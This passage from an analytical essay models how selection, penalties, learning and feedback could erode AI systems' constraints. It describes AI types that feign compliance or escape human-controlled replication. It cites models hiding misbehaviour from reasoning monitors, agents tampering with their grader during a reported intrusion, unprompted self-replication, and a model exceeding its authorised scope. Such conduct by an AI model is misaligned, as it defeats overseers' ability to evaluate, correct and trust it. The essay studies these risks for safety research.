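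His reply assumes that no group of selectors has much more effect than the others. Suppose 90% of selectors make 1.05 copies of a constrained system for every copy of an unconstrained one, while the other 10% make two copies of an unconstrained system for every copy of a constrained one. A constrained system then gets 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.045 copies on average, and an unconstrained one gets 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.10. The ratio is 0.95, as in the running example, so the constrained type falls to half the population by generation 43 even though 90% of selectors prefer it.

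Müller and his co-authors point out that selection acts at several stages. A company may select for docility, and platforms may then select for engagement or for getting past filters. Fitness multiplies across stages, so if developers favour constrained systems by a factor of 1.10 and users later copy them only 0.86 times as often as their rivals, the product is again about 0.95. Boudry answers that people are still doing the breeding. He compares the harm to that of tobacco companies designing addictive cigarettes, and attributes it to human motives rather than blind evolution.

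Boudry may well be right about where the harm comes from, but this makes little difference to value erosion. A system can obey its owner perfectly and still harm everyone else, and owners can breed such systems deliberately. His argument therefore counts against the forecast that AI systems will come to seek power for themselves, but much less against the forecast that systems serving human values in general will become less common.

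Another objection is that breeding cows for higher milk yields doesn't make them harder to control, but developers select AI systems for cognitive capacity, and superior cognition is what lets humans control cows. Boudry replies that decades of selection have made chess programs far stronger than any grandmaster without making them harder to control. He has a point that ability does not create a wish to dominate, but chess programs are a poor test of control because all they can do is choose chess moves.

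The two sides also disagree about deception. Müller and his co-authors argue that existing models can already deceive, which makes it harder for selectors to tell which systems are safe. Boudry considers much of this behaviour an artefact of models continuing a story plausibly, and adds that deception lowers fitness because laboratories retrain models that show it. But retraining can only lower the fitness of deception that developers notice. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that evaluators have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, and that tests of behaviour can easily miss rare catastrophic failures.

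Darwin recognized that breeders do not control everything that changes under their care. According to *The Concepts of "Domestication" and "Artificial Selection"*, a study of his work, he thought natural selection would inevitably continue in a human-made environment. He also considered "unconscious selection", which happens without anyone intending the result, fundamental to the history of domestication. Control over reproduction is therefore a weaker safeguard than Boudry and Friederich's test suggests.

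The remaining dispute is mostly about how close AI systems are to reproducing on their own. In their July reply, Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting. They grant that this ability did not evolve but argue that it could make uncontrolled evolution possible, and they want regulators to act before the evidence is complete. Boudry expects feral systems to resemble computer viruses, which have been in an arms race with defenders for decades without causing a true catastrophe. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI Needs Operational Risk Thresholds*, find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but say regulators cannot apply it without measurable thresholds.

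Both sides accept that imperfect control can backfire. Antibiotics that kill most bacteria leave the resistant ones to multiply, and partial control of evolving AI systems would likewise favour the systems best at evading it.

### A penalty that can be too harsh

Lo and Zhao put numbers on this problem. In their model of human control, evaluators judge every AI instance and reduce the offspring of those they consider self-directed by a fraction π, the penalty. If π is 1, the instance leaves no offspring. Evaluators make mistakes in both directions, each with probability ε. To isolate the effect of the penalty, the model omits the shocks and rewards of the insurance argument. It has four heritable types:

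| Type | Offspring, as a fraction of m |
|---|---|
| Self-directed | 1 − (1 − ε)π |
| Genuinely compliant | (1 − c)(1 − επ) |
| Feigned compliance | 1 − c_D |
| Escape | 1 − c_E |

A self-directed instance avoids the loss c that comes from serving humans, but evaluators catch it with probability 1 − ε. A genuinely compliant instance loses c, and evaluators mistakenly penalise it with probability ε. An instance can also feign compliance, staying self-directed but giving up c_D to pass every evaluation, or escape, giving up c_E to replicate outside the channels that humans control. The model represents these two options only by their losses.

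Genuine compliance beats open self-direction when (1 − c)(1 − επ) is greater than 1 − (1 − ε)π. Solving for the penalty gives

π > c / (1 − 2ε + cε).

To beat the two evasive types as well, genuine compliance must also satisfy

π < (min(c_D, c_E) − c) / (ε(1 − c)).

Lo and Zhao use c = 0.10, ε = 0.10, c_D = 0.15 and c_E = 0.20. The lower bound is then 0.10/0.81, or about 0.123, and the upper bound is 0.05/0.09, or about 0.556. Offspring at three penalties, again as fractions of m, show what happens inside and outside this window:

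| Penalty | Self-directed | Genuinely compliant | Feigned compliance | Escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | **0.910** | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 0.3 | 0.730 | **0.873** | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 0.9 | 0.190 | 0.819 | **0.850** | 0.800 |

Only false accusations limit how harsh the penalty should be. A harsher penalty hurts compliant systems that evaluators misjudge, but has no effect on systems that evade it by always passing or by replicating elsewhere. If evaluators never failed a compliant system, no penalty would be too harsh, as long as both kinds of evasion put a system at a greater disadvantage than compliance does.

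Better evaluation quickly widens the range of penalties that make genuine compliance the fittest type. With an error rate of 5 percent, the range extends to the maximum penalty. At 20 percent it narrows to between about 0.16 and 0.28, and at about 27 percent it disappears. It also disappears at an error rate of 10 percent if feigning compliance reduces fitness by only about 0.11 instead of 0.15.

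Lo and Zhao mention an experiment that is consistent with this. When researchers penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning, strong optimisation led the models to hide the misbehaviour instead of stopping it. This makes the mechanism plausible, but the experiment does not estimate the costs that the window depends on.

The penalty model is also relevant to the domestication dispute. All its systems except the escape type reproduce only through channels that humans control. These systems are domesticated by Boudry and Friederich's test, but selection can still favour those that feign compliance.

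### Adding a leader who plans

Lo and Zhao's penalty stays the same whatever happens to the population. Stackelberg evolutionary games add someone who chooses the penalty with its consequences in mind. They are named after the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied markets where one firm moves first, knowing that its rivals will react. *Stackelberg evolutionary game theory* (Stein, Salvioli and colleagues, 2023) describes the evolutionary version, in which a rational leader faces followers that evolve.

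Researchers have mainly applied these games to medicine and the management of natural resources. In *Stackelberg Evolutionary Games of Cancer Treatment*, a physician chooses a dose to maximise the patient's quality of life, and the cancer cells adapt to the treatment by natural selection. *Fisheries management as a Stackelberg Evolutionary Game* distinguishes managers who foresee only how many fish a given catch will leave from those who also foresee how fishing will change the traits that the survivors pass on.

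The leader works out where the followers will end up under each available policy, then chooses the policy whose outcome she likes best. Ganzfried (2026), in *Evolutionarily Stable Stackelberg Equilibrium*, requires that outcome to be evolutionarily stable, meaning that no rare mutant can invade. Formally, the leader looks for the policy σ that gives her the highest payoff U(σ, x), where x is in E(σ), the set of stable states that σ allows.

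The penalty model shows what foresight is worth. Suppose 89 percent of systems are openly self-directed, 10 percent are genuinely compliant and 1 percent feign compliance, with no escape type. A regulator who thinks only about the first two groups will want the harshest penalty she can get, because it removes self-directed systems fastest. A regulator who also foresees feigned compliance might start with a penalty of 0.9 and cut it to 0.3 after five generations. Using Lo and Zhao's costs, the share of genuinely compliant systems develops as follows:

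| Policy | Generation 5 | Generation 10 | Generation 30 | Generation 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 throughout | 89% | 87% | 77% | 20% |
| 0.3 throughout | 21% | 39% | 92% | 99% |
| 0.9, then 0.3 | 89% | 90% | 94% | 99% |

The constant harsh policy looks excellent for ten generations but is by far the worst after a hundred. Stein and colleagues report a similar pattern in real applications, where constant aggression, such as overfishing, is often the leader's worst strategy.

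A regulator who compared the constant harsh and constant mild penalties by pass rate would wrongly choose the harsh one. At generation 100, about 98 percent of systems pass evaluation under the harsh penalty, because those that feign compliance always pass. Only 90 percent pass under the mild penalty, because evaluators wrongly fail a tenth of the compliant systems.

The leader in a Stackelberg game cannot always predict where the followers will settle, because one policy may allow several stable states. Ganzfried defines an optimistic solution, in which the followers settle in the state best for the leader, and a pessimistic one, in which they settle in the worst. The difference would matter in a population like Chassang's, where norm enforcers and selfish farms can each resist a small invasion. Some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, have no stable state, but Ganzfried's method assumes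 that at least one exists.

Requiring stability also rules out some outcomes that seem safe but would not last. One of Ganzfried's examples has two follower types, and the leader gains only from the first. Followers get nothing from any encounter, except that two followers of the second type each get 1 when they meet. If every follower is of the first type, no single follower gains by switching, so an ordinary leader–follower analysis could predict that this state will last. But once a few followers of the second type appear, they gain from meeting one another, and their type spreads.

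The leader in any of these games has to know the followers' options, and what they lose by taking each one, to choose well. The games also usually have a single leader, whereas the companies and governments that regulate AI systems compete with one another. Unlike fish, which do not study the fisheries manager, a capable AI system could study its evaluators.

### AI systems that learn

A second paper by the same pair, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compares how fast a population adjusts by selection, by learning and by search. In each generation the environment rewards one of two actions, the same one for everybody, and any instance that took the other action leaves no offspring. A lineage grows fastest if it divides its instances between the actions in proportion to how often the environment rewards each. If the environment rewards an action with probability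 p and a fraction f of the lineage takes it, the growth lost per generation is

p·log(p/f) + (1 − p)·log((1 − p)/(1 − f)).

Lo and Zhao call this quantity growth regret. The environment then changes permanently, which leaves most of the population with outdated behaviour.

Suppose the environment used to reward an action in 50 percent of generations and now rewards it in 80 percent. A lineage still adapted to the old rate loses 0.193 in log growth per generation relative to one adapted to the new rate. Under "Darwinian evolution", in the paper's terminology, behaviours stay fixed and the adapted lineage gradually displaces the outdated one. In the long run, the population's regret shrinks by about 32 percent per generation. Adaptation takes longer if the adapted lineage starts out rare: reducing its initial share from 1 percent to 0.01 percent adds roughly 24 generations. If it is absent,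 the population never adapts.

Under Lamarckian evolution, instances also learn and pass on what they have learned. If learning closes 20 percent of the remaining gap in behaviour each generation, regret eventually shrinks by 36 percent per generation, and the population adapts even if no instance had the right behaviour at the start. Slower learning can slow adaptation in the long run. If learning closes only 10 percent of the gap, regret eventually shrinks by 19 percent per generation, which is slower than under selection alone, because the learners improve enough that the adapted lineage loses most of its advantage over them.

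Agent-directed evolution adds a search step before learning, in which the system generates n variants of its behaviour and an outside evaluator keeps the best. On the easiest problems, this adds 2(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) to the rate at which the logarithm of regret falls. With learning still at 20 percent, one variant cuts regret by about 91 percent in a typical generation, and ten cut it by 99.8 percent. On harder problems the gain is smaller and approaches a ceiling as n grows.

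These speeds apply when every variant moves in the right direction and the evaluator has the right target. When Lo and Zhao give the evaluator a wrong target, more search takes the system to the wrong behaviour faster, while its measured performance keeps improving. Natural selection on actual outcomes can eventually correct the population, but this may be slow.

In a forecast of value erosion, learning belongs in the transmission term of the Price equation, where even a small amount can have a large effect. If 5 percent of the constrained type's offspring in the running example learn to drop their constraints, the constrained share falls to half in about 9 generations instead of 43. Learning in the other direction could slow or reverse the decline, so a modeller needs to know what the systems learn from.

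*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) studies this question with agents that must choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. One policy always puts the task first. It thrives in a closed test environment that rewards only completed tasks, but its lineage dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct instead. Another policy gives each objective a fixed weight. If the task is valuable enough, this agent eventually breaks the rule almost every time, even where humans never reward doing so. A third policy learns from experience how often humans reward each choice and gradually matches those frequencies in its own choices, which the paper calls socialisation.

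Socialisation can wear off under later training. Suppose an agent chooses between good conduct and the task in proportion to the rewards it has received for each, starting with one imaginary reward for both. After 100 experiences in which humans rewarded good conduct 90 times, it chooses good conduct with probability 91/102, or 89 percent. If developers then train it in a sandbox that rewards only the task, this probability drops below half after 81 exposures, and the agent already puts the task first in more than a third of cases after 40. If humans had instead rewarded good conduct 900 times out of 1,000, the drop below half would take 801 exposures. An agent that remembers only its latest 50 rewards would start to favour the task after about 23 exposures, however long its earlier training lasted.

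A hard prohibition avoids this problem because later experience cannot weaken it, but experience also cannot correct it if the rule is wrong. Brennan and colleagues tested similar ideas on small neural networks and found that both the training target and memory affected the results, but they do not claim that deployed language models follow the same mechanism. Their agents also learn whatever the environment rewards, so a badly designed environment can socialise them towards bad conduct just as effectively.

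### AI systems that foresee selection

In all of these models, agents adjust after the environment has rewarded or penalised something, or after an evaluator has compared their variants. They do not anticipate future rewards or reason about why selectors choose as they do. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that more capable systems might anticipate selection, deliberately adapt to it, or influence the institutions that evaluate them.

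If AI systems can plan ahead, the number of generations a model predicts could be far too high. Under the constant penalty of 0.9, systems that feign compliance start out one-tenth as numerous as genuinely compliant ones and need 62 generations to catch up. If the compliant systems could work out the advantage of feigning and chose to act on it, the same change could happen within one generation. An observer who had fitted a selection coefficient to the earlier data would have had no warning. Systems that cared about human values could instead use their foresight to warn people about the trend or refuse to join it. Which of these happens depends on the systems' goals, which fitness data do not reveal.

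An incident in the summer of 2026 gives some evidence that AI agents pay attention to how people select them. Brennan and colleagues describe an OpenAI evaluation with roughly 1,200 agents, about 700 of which took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An independent investigation found that much of the agents' activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. It also found that agents sometimes refused, showed restraint, or helped without benefiting themselves. Brennan and colleagues caution that these observations do not establish how the agents acquired their behaviour. The observations do suggest that treating AI systems as passive carriers of a fixed trait is already a poor approximation in some settings.

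The Stackelberg model would also be a worse fit for AI systems that influence their evaluators. If regulators rely on an AI system's advice when they set a penalty, the system can affect the policy before responding to it, so the regulator is no longer clearly the leader.

### Two decisions by developers in 2026

In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. This fits Boudry and Friederich's account well, since people held back a system because they disliked its behaviour. In the running example, the constrained type's disadvantage would disappear if developers shelved 5 percent of unconstrained systems and no constrained ones.

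Shelving a release may not end a lineage, because the developer can keep the base model and train it further. If half of the shelved systems left as many descendants this way as they would have if released, developers would have to shelve 10 percent to get the same effect as shelving 5 percent that left none. Further training might remove the unwanted behaviour, or it might only teach the model to pass the tests.

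Anthropic's decision fits Hendrycks's account better. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026 in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Competition weakened a safety commitment, as Hendrycks predicted, but Anthropic planned the change without first having to pause, lose its customers and be replaced by a less cautious rival.

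A replicator model could reproduce the direction of Anthropic's change but would probably get its speed wrong, because the company acted on an expected loss. A Stackelberg model with one regulator would also have trouble, because the planner was a competitor and its willingness to pause depended on what other planners did. An agreement that also bound its rivals could change its decision about pausing without changing the fitness of any AI system. A forecast would also need estimates of how often developers hold systems back and how often a rival releases something similar in the meantime, which we can't get from these two decisions.

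## Fitness held constant while agents change their surroundings

Even when nobody plans ahead, a constrained system's disadvantage is unlikely to stay at 5 percent for a hundred generations. How much a company loses by being cautious depends on how many of its rivals are also cautious, which is part of the mix of types, and on how much harm its customers have seen recently. That experience of harm is part of the environment, and it can affect what customers buy long after the systems that caused it are gone.

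### Fitness that depends on the mix of types

Biologists call a type's fitness frequency-dependent if it changes with the types' shares of the population. Frequency dependence alone need not change a forecast. *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback* (Weitz, Eksin and colleagues, 2016) begins with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player either cooperates or defects. Two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. If players meet at random and a share x of them cooperate, a cooperator averages 3x and a defector 1 + 4x. The defector's lead, 1 + x, varies with the mix but is always positive, so defectors take over, as they would if they had a constant fitness advantage.

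The forecast changes if the fitness advantage switches from one type to the other. In the snowdrift game, defectors do better when cooperators are common and cooperators do better when they are rare, so the population settles at a mixture of the two.

Suppose, similarly, that buyers in the running example grow warier as unconstrained systems spread, so that the constrained type's fitness relative to its rival is 1.04 − 0.10x, where x is the constrained share. At the starting share of 90 percent, relative fitness is still 0.95. But the constrained type has about 60 percent of the population at generation 50, compared with 41 percent under constant fitness, and 46 percent at generation 100, compared with 5 percent. Its share eventually settles at 40 percent. This is still value erosion, because the fall is lasting, but the constrained type no longer comes close to extinction.

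### Environments that the types alter

In a frequency-dependent model, two populations with the same mix of types always have the same fitnesses. This assumption fails if past behaviour has changed the surroundings. In a market where half the systems are constrained, the constrained systems may do well after a scandal and badly after ten years without one.

Lewontin, who gave the three-part test for natural selection, put the point in a pair of equations in 1983. Let O be the state of the organisms and E the state of their environment. He argued that biologists usually wrote

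dO/dt = f(O, E) and dE/dt = g(E),

so that organisms respond to an environment that changes only for its own reasons. Since organisms also build, deplete and pollute, he replaced the second equation with

dE/dt = g(O, E).

The two equations must then be solved together. The running example is simpler than either version, because its environment never changes at all.

Weitz and colleagues apply this idea to the replicator equation. Their environment has a state n between 0 (depleted) and 1 (rich). In a rich environment the payoffs are those of the prisoner's dilemma. In a depleted one they are reversed, so that cooperating always pays better. Cooperators restore the environment and defectors degrade it. If cooperators restore it at twice the rate at which defectors degrade it, the model is

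ε · dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 + x)(1 − 2n)

dn/dt = n(1 − n)(3x − 1).

A small ε means behaviour changes quickly compared with the environment. The share of cooperators grows whenever n is below one half, and the environment improves whenever x is above one third.

Weitz and colleagues had pastures, microbes and vaccination in mind. For AI, one could read n as the public's trust in AI systems, with constrained systems as the cooperators. The loop then has four stages:

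1. Trust is low and constrained systems are rare. Buyers check what they are getting, so constrained systems spread.
2. Constrained systems pass one third of the population. Harm becomes less frequent and trust recovers.
3. Trust passes one half. Buyers stop checking, and unconstrained systems gain ground because they do more for the same price.
4. Constrained systems fall below one third. Harm accumulates, trust drops below one half, and buyers start checking again.

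The size of the swings follows from dividing the first equation by the second and integrating. The quantity

[n(1 − n)]^(1/ε) · x(1 − x)/(1 + x)²

never changes along a path. If constrained systems start at 90 percent with trust at one half, their share falls to 2.7 percent, climbs back to 90, and repeats this forever. The value of ε affects how far trust moves and how long a cycle takes, but not these two extremes.

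A modeller who measured fitness once and then held it constant would forecast a takeover by unconstrained systems if trust was high at the time, or by constrained systems if trust was low. Either forecast would be wrong about the long-run outcome, even though the measurement was correct when it was made.

In a cycle, the share of constrained systems always recovers, so this is not value erosion as defined here, but it may still be a bad outcome. Trust returns to its starting point only if 3x − 1 averages zero over the cycle, so constrained systems average exactly one third of the population. In a finite population, a type that falls to 2.7 percent might also disappear by chance, and copying cannot bring it back. *Spatial interactions and oscillatory tragedies of the commons* (2019) develops a version of the model with individual agents to study the effects of chance and location.

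### What decides between cycles, a stable mix and takeover

The endless cycle above depends on the payoffs in the two environments being mirror images. With other payoffs, the swings can grow or die away. Tilman, Plotkin and Akçay (2020), in *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks*, describe the difference using four incentives. Two are the gains from leading or following a "gold rush" of defection when the environment is rich. The other two are the gains from leading or following an "environmental movement" back to cooperation when it is depleted. A leader switches while everyone else still behaves the old way, and a follower switches after everyone else has.

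Weitz and colleagues give two examples, which have these incentives:

| Incentive | Swings grow | Swings die away |
|---|---|---|
| Lead a gold rush | 0.5 | 3 |
| Follow a gold rush | 0.25 | 1 |
| Lead a return to cooperation | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| Follow a return to cooperation | 1.5 | 1.5 |

When all four incentives are positive, as they are here, the swings grow if the product of the two incentives to follow exceeds the product of the two incentives to lead. In the first example the products are 0.375 and 0.125, so the swings grow. The population spends longer and longer near each extreme before it jumps to the next, and an observer could easily mistake a long stay for a permanent state. In the second example the products are 1.5 and 2.85, and the population settles with one third cooperators and the environment at about 0.40.

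Feedback does not always save the cooperators. Weitz and colleagues kept defection profitable in a rich environment and worked through every case for a depleted one:

| In a depleted environment, cooperating pays better | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|
| Whatever others do | Cycles or a stable mix |
| Only when others defect | A stable mix, in an environment that may stay depleted |
| Only when others cooperate | Defectors take over |
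| Never | Defectors take over |

Value erosion depends partly on whether the damage done by unconstrained AI systems makes constrained ones more competitive. A series of data thefts by AI agents might have this effect, because buyers would then pay for restraint. If the damage falls mostly on people who don't buy these systems, such as readers who can no longer tell reliable text from machine-made filler, constrained systems remain at a competitive disadvantage even as the surroundings get worse.

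Cycles are also less common than one might expect from the trust story. In the model by Weitz and colleagues, the environment changes only through what the types do to it. Tilman and colleagues studied resources that regrow and pollutants that decay on their own, and found that cycles then occur only if the environment changes slowly compared with behaviour. In one of their examples, the environment moves towards the current mix at the rate dn/dt = ε(x − n), where ε is now the speed of the environment relative to behaviour. The four incentives, in the order of the table above, are 2, 1, 1 and 3. The population settles at 58 percent cooperators if ε is above about 0.065 and cycles only if it is lower.

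They also tested the story of overfishing in which fleets expand, the stock collapses, boats stay in port and the stock recovers. The simplest version of the model never produces a lasting cycle. The gain from fishing harder depends on the stock but not on how many others are doing it, so boats have no extra incentive to follow others, and the fleet settles at a mixture of high and low effort. An analyst who expects markets to swing back after every excess would need to explain why joining a trend pays more than starting one.

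### Why the Price equation cannot be run forward alone

The Price equation holds however fitness changes, but it does not determine the next generation's selection term, which is the covariance between the trait and relative fitness. Biologists call this limitation dynamic insufficiency.

With two types and exact copying, the selection term is

x(1 − x)(f_C − f_U)/F,

where f_C and f_U are the fitnesses of the constrained and unconstrained types. In the running example's first generation it is −0.0047, which takes the constrained share from 90.0 to 89.5 percent. Here are three possible second generations, all with that same first one:

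| What happens after generation 1 | f_C, with f_U = 1 | Selection term in generation 2 | Share after generation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 0.95 | −0.0049 | 89.0% |
| Buyers react to a scandal | 1.05 | +0.0045 | 90.0% |
| A regulator stops enforcing its rules | 0.80 | −0.0228 | 87.2% |

The Price equation holds exactly in every row, but someone who knew everything about generation 1 could not use it to predict which row would come next, because the equation does not include the scandal or the regulator.

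Reusing the old covariance does not work even if fitness is constant. The selection term in the first row has already changed slightly because the shares have changed. A forecast that subtracted 0.0047 in every generation would reach a share of zero at generation 191 and then go negative. An equation for how the covariance changes would contain a more complicated statistic of the population, which would need its own equation.

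A forecaster has to either measure the covariance every generation or add a model that predicts it. Measuring accurately describes the past, but the forecast comes entirely from the added model, which might be constant fitness, a rule like 1.04 − 0.10x, or a second equation for the environment.

### Humans and AI systems that change each other

The most detailed model of this kind for AI comes from Lo and Zhao, whose insurance argument treated human help as fixed. In their joint model, AI systems affect how fast the human population grows, and the number of humans affects how much help AI systems can get after a shock. Human growth per human generation is

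γ + Λ(ν) · [a·β₊ − (1 − a)·β₋].

Here γ is the human population's growth rate without AI, a is the aligned share of AI activity, β₊ is the benefit of aligned activity, and β₋ is the harm of self-directed activity. The exposure Λ rises with ν, the number of AI instances per human, so AI has little effect while it is rare. In the simulations, which cap Λ, the human population can keep growing at the highest exposure only if at least 32 percent of AI activity is aligned.

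The aligned share that selection favours depends in turn on the humans. Lo and Zhao simulate lineages that can restore themselves to some extent, with a 10 percent chance of a shock per AI generation, an alignment cost of 20 percent and a targeting accuracy of 0.98. If H is the human population in the model's units, their formula for the best aligned share becomes approximately

a = 0.48 − 0.47/H.

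Alignment disappears when H is below about 0.97 and passes the required 32 percent when H is about 2.9. As the human population grows, its help becomes more valuable, so AI systems become more aligned, which helps the population grow further. If the population shrinks, the same feedback makes it shrink further.

AI is rare at first, so the human population grows even though alignment is below 32 percent. If H passes 2.9 before AI becomes abundant, alignment stays high enough for the human population to keep growing. If AI becomes abundant first, the human population shrinks towards zero and alignment falls to zero.

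Shocks can determine whether humans win, because they set back AI growth and give humans time. In one run, five shocks hit in the first human generation, and alignment passed the required share in human generation 4. In another run with the same parameters and starting state, only one shock hit in the first human generation, and humans declined. Humans won within 10 human generations (250 to 300 years) in 52 percent of 1,000 random shock sequences. The parameters are illustrative, so this figure is not a real-world probability, but the variation between runs shows that a single forecast curve could be badly misleading even if every parameter were known.

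The outcome is different if AI lineages cannot restore themselves at all. With targeting accuracy lowered to 0.80, selection favours an aligned share of 20 percent, which is too low for humans to keep growing once AI is abundant. As humans decline, they can restore fewer systems, so each shock cuts the AI population more deeply until it collapses. Humans then recover, and AI grows again after them. Lo and Zhao show this rise and fall in a single simulated path. They prove only that the human population does not shrink to zero, and leave open whether the two populations keep fluctuating or settle.

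The aligned share stays at 20 percent throughout this cycle, because without self-restoration it does not depend on the number of humans. Only the sizes of the two populations change. A replicator model, which tracks only each type's share of the AI population, would therefore show no change while the number of humans rose and collapsed. This is one reason to define value erosion by influence as well as share.

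In another version, humans have only a fixed amount of help to give, so each AI instance gets less as AI multiplies. If lineages can grow without help, alignment eventually disappears permanently, even though neither the technology nor human targeting has worsened. If lineages need help to grow, shocks repeatedly shrink the AI population, and alignment returns each time in the simulated path.

In all these simulations, AI behaviour shifts immediately to whatever selection favours under current conditions. Real adjustment takes time, and this delay could change the outcome when competitors are closely matched.

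### Hundreds of language-model agents

Experiments with simulated users provide some evidence on how the surroundings affect which AI agents people copy. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked three language models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) to write strategies for three games. For half the strategies, they instructed each model to be "Collective", using words such as "altruistic" in the instructions, and for the other half to be "Selfish". The model first described each strategy in plain language and then turned it into code. This produced 9,216 strategies, or 512 for each combination of model, attitude and game.

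The games all set private gain against the common good over 20 rounds:

- In the public goods game, a player can keep one unit or contribute it to a pot that doubles and is shared equally.
- In the collective risk game, everyone benefits if at least half the players contribute.
- In the common pool game, players take a little or a lot from a stock that regrows, and the stock is gone for good if everyone takes a lot in the first round.

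The researchers then simulated 512 users, each with an assistant defined by its model and attitude. In every generation the users played four games in groups of either 4 or 64. Each user then compared payoffs with one randomly chosen peer and copied that peer's model and attitude with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(peer's payoff − own payoff)).

Payoffs ran from 0 to 1, so a user copied an equally successful peer half the time and the most successful possible peer at most 73 percent of the time. Each gene (model or attitude) also had a 0.25 percent chance of mutating. Willis and colleagues ran this for 2,000 generations, 100 times for each game and group size, and averaged the last 100 generations. Welfare is on a scale from the worst possible total payoff to the best:

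| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

In all three games, the population moved towards a state where Selfish assistants dominated and welfare was low when groups had 64 members. With groups of 4, Collective users remained numerous in two of the games.

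In the public goods game, a player who contributes one unit gets back 0.50 in a group of 4 but only 0.03 in a group of 64. The makeup of small groups also varies more by chance, and a group that happens to consist entirely of Collective assistants does very well, so others copy its members. Willis and colleagues think this group selection probably explains why Collective users survived.

Strategies with the same label had quite different fitness in small and large groups. In the common pool game, Gemini's strategies made up 84 percent of the population with groups of 4, split almost evenly between Collective and Selfish, but only 19 percent with groups of 64. In the collective risk game, GPT's Selfish strategies rose from 38 to 80 percent. A selection coefficient measured in small groups would have predicted fitness in large groups poorly.

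Players in the common pool game alter their environment, yet this did not preserve restraint in large groups. Judging from the model by Weitz and colleagues, this is probably because a depleted stock never gives restraint an immediate advantage. However low the stock is, taking a lot yields twice as much in that round as taking a little. This case corresponds to the last row of the earlier table, in which defectors take over.

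Separate tests of how one model's strategies performed together were also evidence against a fixed effect per agent. In the public goods game, welfare in groups of Claude or GPT strategies dropped sharply once the share of Collective strategies fell to around 40 percent. Many of these Collective strategies cooperated only if enough others had cooperated in the previous round. Losing one more cooperative agent can therefore reduce welfare slightly or greatly, depending on the Collective share.

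The simulation leaves out brand loyalty, switching costs and every preference other than payoff, and its agents cannot communicate or build reputations. The results changed with the strength of selection, although larger groups remained riskier. Willis and colleagues describe the outcomes as states that selection pushes towards, and they make no claim about how fast a real market would reach them. A Selfish assistant in their games serves its own user faithfully, so the value that erodes is consideration for other people.

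### Changes in the people who choose

Human preferences are also part of the environment of AI systems, perhaps the most important part, since people decide what to copy. If using AI systems changes what people want from them, their fitness changes even if the systems stay the same.

There is little direct evidence that AI systems change the people who select them. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) collects related findings from other researchers but reports no new measurements. Algorithmic recommendations shape users' later interests, and socially interactive agents can influence people's behaviour while adapting to their preferences. In experiments, a few bots that behaved partly at random helped groups of people coordinate. These findings make such an effect plausible, but none shows whether people who use unconstrained systems come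 to want constrained ones more or less.

The outcome depends heavily on how buyers respond as unconstrained systems spread. In the earlier variation on the running example, buyers grew warier and the constrained type kept 40 percent. Suppose they instead get used to whatever is common, so that the constrained type's relative fitness is 0.77 + 0.20x, which again starts at 0.95. The constrained share then falls to half in about 28 generations, instead of 43 with constant fitness, and the decline keeps getting harder to reverse. At generation 10, the share is about 84 or 85 percent whether buyers grow warier, get used to what is common or don't change, so early data would hardly distinguish the three cases.

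Lo and Zhao also describe how the effort of checking AI systems might change the selectors. Someone has to examine the systems to direct help towards the aligned ones. If the benefits of aligned AI reach everyone equally, people who skip this work do better than those who do it, and careful checking dies out. Targeting accuracy then falls towards one half, and alignment disappears with it. If checkers keep enough of the benefit for themselves, checking can survive, but only if enough people already do it. Lo and Zhao treat checking as an inherited trait, which would make the change very slow. Habits and company policies could spread much faster by imitation, but the model does not cover them.

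### When constant fitness is a fair approximation

Assuming constant fitness gives good forecasts over periods too short for the surroundings to change much. Suppose the constrained type's disadvantage in the running example shrinks, with the selection coefficient starting at −0.051 and rising by 0.001 per generation. At generation 10 the constrained share is 84.9 percent, and the constant-fitness forecast is 84.4 percent. By generation 43 the share is 71 percent, and the forecast is 50 percent. The error in the log odds grows roughly with the square of the number of generations, so doubling the horizon roughly quadruples it.

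Changes that affect all types equally, such as a general fall in the price of computing power, do not make the forecast less accurate at any horizon, because each type's share of the population depends only on its relative fitness. Tilman and colleagues found something similar in their fishery model, where a market price that fell as the catch rose did not produce cycles, because it affected all boats in the same way.

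The approximation is also reasonable while AI systems are too few to alter their surroundings. In Lo and Zhao's joint model, when AI is rare relative to humans, exposure is close to zero and the human population grows almost as it would without AI. The approximation suits a niche product competing with similar products in a large, stable market for much the same reason.

If the environment adjusts very quickly, it matches the current mix of types, so a modeller can drop the second equation and make fitness depend on the shares alone, as in the rule 1.04 − 0.10x. The hardest case is an environment that changes at about the same pace as the population, or somewhat more slowly, because fitness then depends on past behaviour as well as the current mix. Public trust, law and professional habits probably change over years, and ten AI generations take two and a half to ten years on Lo and Zhao's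 figures. A forecast much longer than that needs an equation for the surroundings.

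## Parameters that the data cannot pin down

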